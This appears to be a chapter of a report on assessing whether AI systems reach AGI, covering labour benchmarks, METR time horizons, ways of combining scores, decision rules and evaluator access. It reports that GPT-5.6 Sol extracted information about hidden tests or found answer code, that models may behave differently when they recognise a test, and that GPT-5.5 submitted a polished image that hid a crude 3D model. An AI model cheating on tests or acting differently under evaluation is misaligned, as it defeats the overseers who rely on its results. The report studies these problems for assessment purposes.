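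The July 2026 scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Published | System | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
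| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models explain only part of the increase up to July. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the data company Scale AI, had also improved the harness. The new version gave agents over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project, and added a second AI that criticised each draft until it accepted the draft or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, which costs more to run, and $50 for the other models.

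Assessors can account for missing results by counting them all as failures. Fable 5's earlier score of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because US export controls interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The Center for AI Safety calculated that failing every missing project would lower the score to 14.6%, which would still put Fable 5 ahead of the other models.

### How much one score can establish

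Fable 5.2's score corresponds to 99 successes in 240 projects. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the share of successes, 0.4125, and *n* is the number of projects. The square root is 0.0318, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.062, so the interval runs from 35.0% to 47.5%. The whole interval is below 50%, which is good evidence that Fable 5.2 wouldn't match the professional on most projects like these. Reducing the margin of error from six points to three would take more than 1,000 projects. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, which is too small a difference to rank them.

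The formula assumes that the 240 projects are a random sample, and it applies only to the kind of work sampled. Suppose that kind made up half of all paid work. A system that succeeded on 41.3% of it might succeed on between 21% and 71% of all paid work, depending on how it did on the other half. This uncertainty is much larger than the sampling error, and adding more freelance projects wouldn't reduce it.

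GDPval excludes manual tasks, and the Remote Labor Index excludes even jobs that combine computer work with in-person work, such as local photography.

**Work with other people.** The index excludes tutoring, because a tutor must respond to a student, and project management, because a manager needs a team. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive unwritten knowledge. Its requests are also precise, although in many jobs finding out what the client wants is a large part of the work. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

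Neither benchmark tracks a worker from one task to the next, so neither can measure what a system would learn on the job. A bookkeeper who has worked for a firm for three years, for example, knows which supplier always invoices late and which of the owner's expenses to query. The index also excludes work such as search-engine optimisation, where the client has to wait to see whether the work succeeded.

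**Responsibility for errors.** An accountant who files false figures has to correct them, explain them to the client and perhaps pay compensation. A benchmark may count an invented figure and an ugly chart equally, as one failed task each. An assessor could ask judges to estimate what each error would have cost the client, and report the worst errors as well as the average.

### Replacing the judges with software

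Human judges are slow and expensive, so both groups tried using AI instead. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. But even with similar agreement on single comparisons, the grader's overall result could differ from the experts', because its errors may mostly favour the AI being tested.

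For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files in real applications, and tuned it to match human judges' combined score of 3.3% for four older agents. In a later test on newer models, the AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the human judges' 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with their 8.3%. It still ranked the agents in nearly the right order.

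GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign project suggests why. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the finished room that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge can discover this only by inspecting the 3D file, and AI judges are weak at operating 3D software for the same reasons that AI workers are.

An automated judge is therefore useful for tracking progress between formal assessments, but not for deciding whether a system has reached a threshold. If it overstated a true score of 20% as much as it overstated GPT-5.5's, the result would be above 50%. An assessor who can't afford human judges for every task should have them grade a random sample of the new system's work and use that sample to correct the automated scores, because tuning the automated judge on older systems isn't enough.

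### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a system's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the system completes in half of its attempts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

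METR's test set has about 230 tasks in about 80 families (METR, 2026). They mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and software checks the results.

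METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written like the educational-testing formula that Desai and colleagues used, with the length of a task as its difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

The human time for a task is *t*, and *H* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β (beta) determines how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. For a system with a horizon of eight hours and a β of 0.46, the curve predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. It predicts 99% success only for tasks of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

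An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The system has about an even chance of success across tasks of that length, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

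METR's tasks can no longer measure the best systems precisely. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval is so wide because the suite has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those are estimates. METR later warned that any measurement above 16 hours on this suite was unreliable.

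Cheating can affect results even more than the shortage of tasks. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted information about the hidden tests or found source code containing the expected answer. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reports. METR considers none of these three figures a robust measurement. Before testing, an assessor should decide how to score cheating. People should also inspect suspicious successes.

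The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. But equal ratios of human time don't always represent equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

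In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on some abilities, but the models were weaker on tasks that require judgment. Models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

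### Why the results differ

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Tasks from 44 mainly digital occupations | Freelance projects, including design, video and 3D modelling | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity |
| Human time | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average | Varies, and serves as the measure of difficulty |
| Judges | Experts who aren't told the source | Trained judges who know the source | Software, with people checking for cheating |
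| Success | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good, and acceptable to a client | Correct by an automatic test |

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index's projects by human working time, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Project length is therefore probably not the main reason for the gap between 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the index. Models could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon therefore can't summarise performance across this kind of work, even though it fits programming fairly well.

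The type of work probably matters more. Many of the index's projects require an agent to operate graphical software and check how something looks, sounds or moves. GDPval's tasks involve more documents and spreadsheets, which language models handle better. In 2025, judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the AIs' work on the index, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%.

Grading methods also affect results. METR has found that its agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when software checks it. A program can pass every test and still be so badly organised that developers would not want to maintain it.

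Because of these differences, an assessor shouldn't average the three results. A system might have a horizon of several days in programming and fail most animation tasks, and both facts would be relevant to a claim about most paid work.

### Whether completing tasks shows ability to do a job

Mazeika and colleagues argue that success across a wide enough range of work would show more general abilities. A calculator took over one task, and the people it replaced could move to others. But an AI that could do all current remote work, without having trained for those particular projects, would probably have many of the general skills people use to learn new jobs. The argument is plausible for a system that succeeds at nearly everything, but much weaker for one that succeeds on 41% of projects.

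METR compares an eight-hour task with what a new employee or outside contractor could do in eight hours, because its human testers also lacked the background knowledge of someone established in the job. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that software can't score. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, posts about METR's results often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, a much stronger claim than METR makes.

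*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data on work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style time horizons that forecasters had estimated from other benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because the estimates are extrapolations and the companies' staff give AI different tasks from METR's. Still, gaps this large make it unsafe to predict a system's performance in a job from its score on tidy tasks.

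Even a small error rate at each step can make a long task likely to fail. If a month's accounts require 20 steps in sequence and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, it has a 36% chance of finishing without an error. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and correct them, so an assessor needs to measure how well a system recovers from errors as well as how often it makes them. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate that experts could save time and money by trying a model first and redoing the work themselves if it isn't good enough, which makes the model valuable even though the expert is still doing the job.

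An assessor could test whether performance on tasks predicts performance in a job by giving systems a few whole jobs. Several firms might each give a system and a newly hired professional the same role for three months, with real colleagues, changing instructions and a manager who records every error and the cost of correcting it. Ten such trials would be too few to represent the economy, but they could show whether a system that matches professionals on most bookkeeping tasks can also keep a firm's books.

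## Turning many results into one judgement

After testing a system's cognitive abilities, its learning and its performance on paid work, an assessor has dozens of results in different units, such as percentiles, actions and hours. A client who asked whether the system is AGI needs a shorter answer. The assessor can present the results side by side as a profile, average them, look only at the weakest one, or use a statistical model to estimate a single underlying capability. To reach a verdict, the assessor also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which results count as a yes.

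### Four summaries of the same scores

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 on ten abilities, giving it 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 out of 10.

The scores add up to 57 out of 100, so the average is 57%. The minimum is zero. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so it is also zero. The profile is the list of ten scores.

An average gives every point equal weight, whether it is for mathematics or memory. The minimum ignores nine of the ten scores, and it would show no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5, since both scored zero for long-term memory storage. The geometric mean uses every score but is extremely sensitive near zero. If GPT-5 had earned a single point for memory storage, its average would have risen from 57% to 58% and its geometric mean from 0% to 49%.

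A profile avoids these distortions, but someone still has to decide how much each weakness matters.

### Whether a strength can make up for a weakness

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average because a high score in one ability can hide the absence of another. The proposed alternative, from October 2025, uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

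M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on *n* abilities. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so we take its limit, which is the geometric mean. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

Suppose a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another. Its ordinary average is 50%, its geometric mean is 30% and its harmonic mean is 18%. A system that scores 50% on both abilities gets 50% on all three. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, or ½∫M(p)dp. It gives the uneven system 31.5% and the even one 50%.

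Fourati applied the measure to the ability scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, using an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| **Coherence-based measure** | **7%** | **24%** |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% here, rather than zero, because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working. The choice of number affects the result more than it should. With the final 57% scores, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives a coherence-based measure of about 23%, while replacing it with a thousandth gives about 28%, even though GPT-5's performance is the same.

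The measure also depends on how finely the assessor divides the abilities. In auditory processing, GPT-5 got full marks for speech recognition and two-thirds for voice, but zero for three smaller parts. Its weighted average for auditory processing was 60%, while Fourati calculates a weighted geometric mean of 1.4%. An assessor who split the abilities finely enough would find zeros in almost all of them.

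Fourati's main argument is that abilities depend on one another. People need working memory to reason, for example, and the weakest part of an engineered system often limits the whole. Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, which is closer to its 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the share of puzzles solved depends on how hard the designers made them.

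Henry Molaison, an American who had brain surgery in 1953, is a well-known human counterexample. He could hardly form any new long-term memories afterwards, yet he still scored above average on an IQ test. Few people would say he lacked general intelligence, but he couldn't live independently, and no employer could have trained him as a bookkeeper. Whether strengths should offset weaknesses therefore depends on what the verdict is for. An assessor comparing minds can reasonably allow some offsetting, but one judging whether a system could take over a job shouldn't let excellent mathematics make up for being unable to remember clients.

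A simple compromise is to require both a minimum average and a minimum score on each ability. For example, a system might need an average of 90% with no ability below 60%. Choosing these thresholds still takes judgement, but a client can understand and debate them more easily than an average over infinitely many exponents.

Fourati also applied the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. This is close to its ordinary average of 72% because the model had no score near zero. But none of the benchmarks tested whether it could retain new information for weeks. Fourati warns that such percentages don't show progress toward AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

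### Putting systems and benchmarks on one scale

Averages can also mislead when systems have taken different tests. Suppose Ana scores 80% on an easy exam and Ben scores 60% on a hard one. If other students took both exams and typically scored 30 points lower on the hard one, Ben is probably the better student. Item response theory makes this kind of comparison systematically, using right and wrong answers to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Burnell and colleagues suggest using it to combine the tasks within each faculty of a cognitive profile.

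The research group Epoch AI applies a similar method to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Because each depends on the other, a computer can solve for both at once by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

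The formula adds one feature to the one that Desai and colleagues used:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α (alpha), the new feature, determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21.

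| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better, but only within a narrow range. Nearly every model above that range scores close to 100%, and nearly every model below it scores close to 0%.

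In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. It produces a probability distribution for each model's score, and Epoch AI publishes the average and the middle 90% range.

The latest values are 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The announcement gives no intervals for these two models, but Epoch AI published intervals for earlier models, using the old method and data from 1 September 2026.

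| Model | Index value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | None; fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The last three intervals overlap so much that the order of those models means little. Using the new method, which allows a more direct comparison, Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities concern capability as the index defines it, and they depend on the statistical model being right.

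The model's curve approaches 100% without ever reaching it, so a perfect score would imply unlimited capability, and the statistician has to replace it with a slightly lower score. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99% corresponds to a capability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% to one 33 points above it. Scores on other benchmarks limit the effect on the estimate, but the choice of replacement can still matter. Tim H (2026) criticises the new method on this point in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The problem will grow as systems get perfect scores on more benchmarks.

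### Why a rising index never reaches AGI

The record index value has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. No point on the scale corresponds to AGI, so extending this trend cannot show when AGI will arrive.

The scale is arbitrary. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every model's capability score and every benchmark's difficulty score would not change the predictions. Epoch AI chose the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum, and Epoch AI says that a value is meaningful only in comparison with others.

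An assessor could add people to the data by giving them the same benchmarks. This would show which models outscore which people, but the assessor would still have to choose the people, and the result would apply only to the abilities that the benchmarks test. A system with no long-term memory could rise on the index indefinitely if none of the benchmarks required such memory.

A single value also hides differences between subjects. When Astra led the index with 166, it scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher for software engineering, at 167. Astra's overall value later rose to 169. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if the model stays the same.

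The index also includes models with as few as four benchmark results, some of them from developers' own reports. Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which reduces the risk that developers report only their best results, but developers can still train for particular benchmarks.

Epoch AI has compared the index with a more practical standard. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that in a later round none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The index is good evidence that one model is more capable than another across many benchmarks, but the assessor has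 to get the threshold from another source.

### How often an all-abilities rule is wrong

Many definitions of AGI suggest that a system must pass a test of every ability. This strict rule is easy to defend in principle, but small errors in the tests add up.

Suppose a system has all ten abilities, and each test correctly passes it 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the rule would reject the system about four times in ten. For the rule to accept it nine times in ten, each test would have to be right 99% of the time.

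The assessor can make the rule more forgiving so that it accepts more qualifying systems, but it may then also accept more that don't qualify. For example, a second system might be slightly too weak in one ability, passing nine tests with the same 95% probability each and the tenth with a probability of 20%.

| Rule | Qualifying system passes | System weak in one ability passes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all ten tests, one trial each | 60% | 13% |
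| Pass at least two of three trials on every test | 93% | 10% |
| Pass at least one of three trials on every test | More than 99% | 49% |
| Pass nine of the ten tests, one trial each | 91% | 69% |
| Pass all ten, with each pass mark two points lower | 90% | 39% |

The last row uses a tolerance band, which allows for measurement error by accepting scores slightly below the pass mark. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points.

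Requiring two passes in three trials is the only change here that reduces both kinds of error. It triples the cost, but an assessor can save money by running the third trial only when the first two disagree. Requiring only one pass in three is much worse, because a weak system gets three chances to be lucky. Excusing one failed test would let a system that completely lacks one ability pass 63% of the time, so the rule would no longer test for all ten abilities.

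These figures assume independent errors, but one mistake can affect several tests. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the assessor sets up the harness wrongly and the system fails everything, and that otherwise the system passes each test 97.9% of the time. Each test still has a pass rate of about 95%, but the chance of passing all ten rises from 60% to 79% because the failures tend to occur together. If they always occurred together, the chance of passing all ten would be 95%.

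Correlation between repeated trials is less helpful. A system that fails a question because it is badly worded will probably fail it again. If all three trials always had the same result, the two-out-of-three rule would accept a qualifying system only 60% of the time, as if the assessor had run each test once. Using new questions for each trial reduces this problem. A faulty harness can affect every trial, so a second person should check it.

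An assessor usually doesn't know these probabilities beforehand, but can estimate them by running the tests several times on other systems. The right balance depends on how much each mistake would harm the people relying on the verdict.

### Who needs a verdict, a level or a profile

A court, or two companies with a contract, may need a yes-or-no verdict because a payment either stops or continues. Such a verdict is easy to act on, but it can make a large sum depend on a tiny difference in results. Under the Microsoft–OpenAI terms of October 2025, one point on one test could in principle have decided who kept billions of dollars.

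The assessor can lower this risk by allowing a third answer, "not established". Suppose the pass mark is 85% of tasks and the system completes 88% of 250 tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 92%, so the system's true success rate might be below the mark. If the system kept completing 88% of tasks, the assessor would need more than 450 tasks for the whole interval to be above 85%. The rule should set the number of extra tasks in advance, since an assessor who keeps testing until a system passes will pass some systems by luck. The contract also has to specify what happens if the answer remains "not established".

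Graded levels, such as those of Morris and colleagues, suit a government or an investor who wants to follow progress and respond in stages. Each boundary still needs a pass mark, but a mistake near one boundary moves the system by only one level. Contracts could use levels too. If a payment fell by a fifth of its original amount at each of five levels, a single disputed result would affect a fifth of the payment instead of all of it.

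Employers and researchers will usually learn most from a profile, which gives a separate score for each ability. A firm that wants a system to answer customers' questions needs to know whether it remembers those customers, and may not care whether it can judge musical rhythm. But a profile also lets each side in a dispute quote only the scores that support its view.

An assessor can provide all three from the same tests, as long as the commissioning document specifies which one settles the matter.

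### Fixing the rule before testing

Anyone who knew GPT-5's ten scores could write a plausible rule to produce either verdict. GPT-5 would pass a rule that required an average of at least 50%, or a score of 6 out of 10 on at least half the abilities. It would fail a rule that required an average of 60%, or at least 1 point on every ability. A justification for a rule therefore proves little if it was written after the results were known.

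Even an honest assessor can pass a system wrongly by choosing how to combine the results after seeing them. Suppose each of five rules has a 10% chance of passing a system that doesn't qualify. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass it would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Rules applied to the same results tend to agree, so the real figure would be lower, but it would exceed 10% unless the rules always made the same mistakes. An assessor who picks the most convincing rule after seeing all five may not notice how much the results influenced the choice.

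The assessor should write down the complete rule for reaching a verdict before testing begins and give a dated copy to someone outside the project. The rule should cover the pass mark, the weight of each test, the number of trials, and how to handle missing results and suspected cheating. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied so much depending on how it treated cheating that this choice alone could easily reverse a verdict.

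Some tests will turn out to be faulty, so the assessor should allow for changes. People who haven't seen the system's scores should decide whether to drop a test, and the assessor should report the verdict both with and without it.

Before using the rule, the assessor can try it on invented results, including those of a system with one severe weakness and another just above every pass mark. If the verdicts look wrong, the assessor can still change the rule without favouring anyone. The assessor should also apply the rule to each person in the human sample. If the definition calls for the ability of a well-educated adult and most well-educated adults fail, the rule is stricter than the definition.

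## Access to the system and secrecy of the tests

An assessor with a decision rule still needs a system to test, and usually only the developer can provide one. The assessor wants to examine the system as fully as possible while revealing as little as possible about the tests to the developer. These aims conflict because developers of the leading commercial models usually let outsiders use them only through the developers' own servers, which receive every question the assessor asks.

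### What each kind of access adds

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators need access to the model, information about it, and time from a developer. The paper covers tests for dangerous capabilities, but shallow access causes similar errors in tests of general ability. In this table, the access in each row helps remove the error in the row above.

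| Access | What the assessor can conclude | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Customers can get at least this performance | Mistaking a refusal for inability |
| Version without safeguards | Refusals don't explain the failures | Mistaking a misread task or a lack of effort for inability |
| Visible reasoning | How the system seems to have reached its answers | Mistaking an unfamiliar format for a missing ability |
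| Fine-tuning | Whether a little practice brings out the ability | Mistaking memory for ability |
| Information on training data | Whether the system had seen the tasks or similar ones | Mistaking the public product for the developer's best system |
| Unreleased internal systems | What the best system the developer discloses can do | Missing a system the developer conceals |

Refusals matter less here than in tests for dangerous capabilities, because developers have little reason to make a model refuse bookkeeping. But a pharmacist's question about lethal doses might trigger a refusal. An assessor who wants to know what the system can do should repeat any refused tasks on a version with fewer safeguards, while an assessor judging the product as sold should count them as failures. The public interface limits how many questions a user can send, which may leave the assessor with too few results.

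Visible reasoning can show that a system misread a task or remembered the answer, as when Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being told it. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research read its models' reasoning since GPT-5. Systems may perform differently when they recognise a test, so a low score is weaker evidence of inability if the system could tell it was being tested.

Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the assessor chooses. If 50 examples raise a score from 30% to 80%, the system probably already had the ability, and the examples showed it what the test required. If the same gain takes 50,000 examples, the assessor may have taught it a new skill. Under a definition of general intelligence based on learning, even 50 examples count as practice, so the assessor should report the scores before and after fine-tuning.

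Some developers have also let evaluators see the probability a model assigns to each possible next token, which reduces random error. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 70% of the time. An assessor who sees only the answers needs about 320 attempts to measure this rate to within five percentage points, but one who sees the probabilities can read it directly. This helps less with a model that reasons before it answers, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning. Developers have reason to be cautious because outsiders can use these probabilities to work out details of a model's design.

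Charnock and colleagues describe levels of training data disclosure, the fullest of which would let evaluators run controlled searches of the data for the test tasks. In January 2026, they found no leading developer that appeared to have given evaluators more than basic information, such as which topics it had excluded from the data. This lack of information is a particular problem for Chollet's definition of intelligence, which depends on how much experience a system has already had.

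Even complete access to one system reveals little about a developer's other systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and missing the rest. Developers also have research models, versions customised for particular clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. One of these might pass an AGI test that the public model fails.

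### The EU's undefined standard

AI developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories to the code promise outside evaluators "adequate" access, which "as appropriate" includes the model's reasoning, its internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter doesn't define either term. It also covers only large-scale risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so it doesn't entitle anyone to access for an AGI assessment.

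Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Developers have often allowed less. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues also propose three levels of access to make "appropriate" more concrete. The lowest, which they consider the minimum under the code, includes a version of the model without safeguards, visible reasoning and 20 business days. The middle level adds fine-tuning and token probabilities, and the highest adds full access to the model's internal workings. This is a sensible interpretation, but the Commission hasn't adopted it, and they accept that others may read the code differently. A contract for an AGI assessment should therefore list the access the assessor will get. If it promises only "appropriate" access, the developer can argue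 about what that means once testing is due to start.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions through the developer's servers, usually for weeks | Abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
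| AAL-2, moderate | Some internal workings, documents and staff interviews, for months | Selective reporting; differences between the tested and deployed models | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Everything about all models, plus records of computing use, for years | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
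| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. AAL-4 is meant for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

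These levels were written for claims about a company's safety and security. The level needed for a claim about general capability depends on the specific claim.

The main evidence that a particular system *is* AGI is good performance, which a developer can't produce by withholding access. The result could still be wrong if the system had seen the tasks before, cheated, or wasn't the system the developer said it was. For this claim, AAL-1 access is enough if the assessor also keeps the tests secret and adds AAL-2's check that the tested and deployed models match.

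The claim that a system is not AGI requires AAL-2, because poor elicitation can be mistaken for inability. The claim that a company has not built AGI requires at least AAL-3, because it covers systems that outsiders may not know exist.

An assessor can't know in advance whether the verdict will be yes or no, so AAL-2 is the right target for judging a named system. But AAL-2 is based on the assumption that the company isn't actively deceiving the assessor, and whether that holds depends on the company's incentives. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have gained from a yes verdict, so it had little reason to hide an ability. If a law imposed heavy duties on anyone who built AGI, developers would gain from a no verdict, so AAL-2 might not be enough.

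### How testing gives the questions away

When an assessor sends a question to a model on a developer's server, the developer receives a copy. If the developer stores it and later trains on stored conversations, even a held-out test can end up in the next model's training data.

A *private* test set stays on computers that the developer can't access. A *semi-private* set is unpublished, but the assessor sends it to developers' servers. Many held-out tests of commercial models are only semi-private because the models run on those servers. ARC Prize limits the damage from a leak by using one set of unpublished games for its leaderboard and another for its competition.

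To keep test questions fully private, the assessor has to run the model where the developer can't see them. This is easy with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. For other models, one option is a secure enclave, hardware that can hide the questions from the developer and the model from the assessor. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of this involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but it covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

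Governments can also host the tests. In July, NIST, the US standards institute, launched a programme that offers voluntary tests on unseen data in an isolated environment (NIST, 2026). NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first three tasks as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks are far too narrow for an AGI assessment.

Most assessors will therefore have to rely on a promise from the developer. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it has given evaluators "zero-data retention where needed", meaning that it doesn't keep their data. The EU code forbids signatories to store or analyse outside evaluators' questions and answers without permission. An outsider usually can't check whether a developer has kept such a promise. The contract excerpts OpenAI published treat the assessor's work product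 as OpenAI's confidential information but don't specifically protect the assessor's questions.

A developer that keeps no records can't look up what went wrong when a test fails for technical reasons. The assessor can instead set aside practice tasks that the developer may see, and use those to fix any problems.

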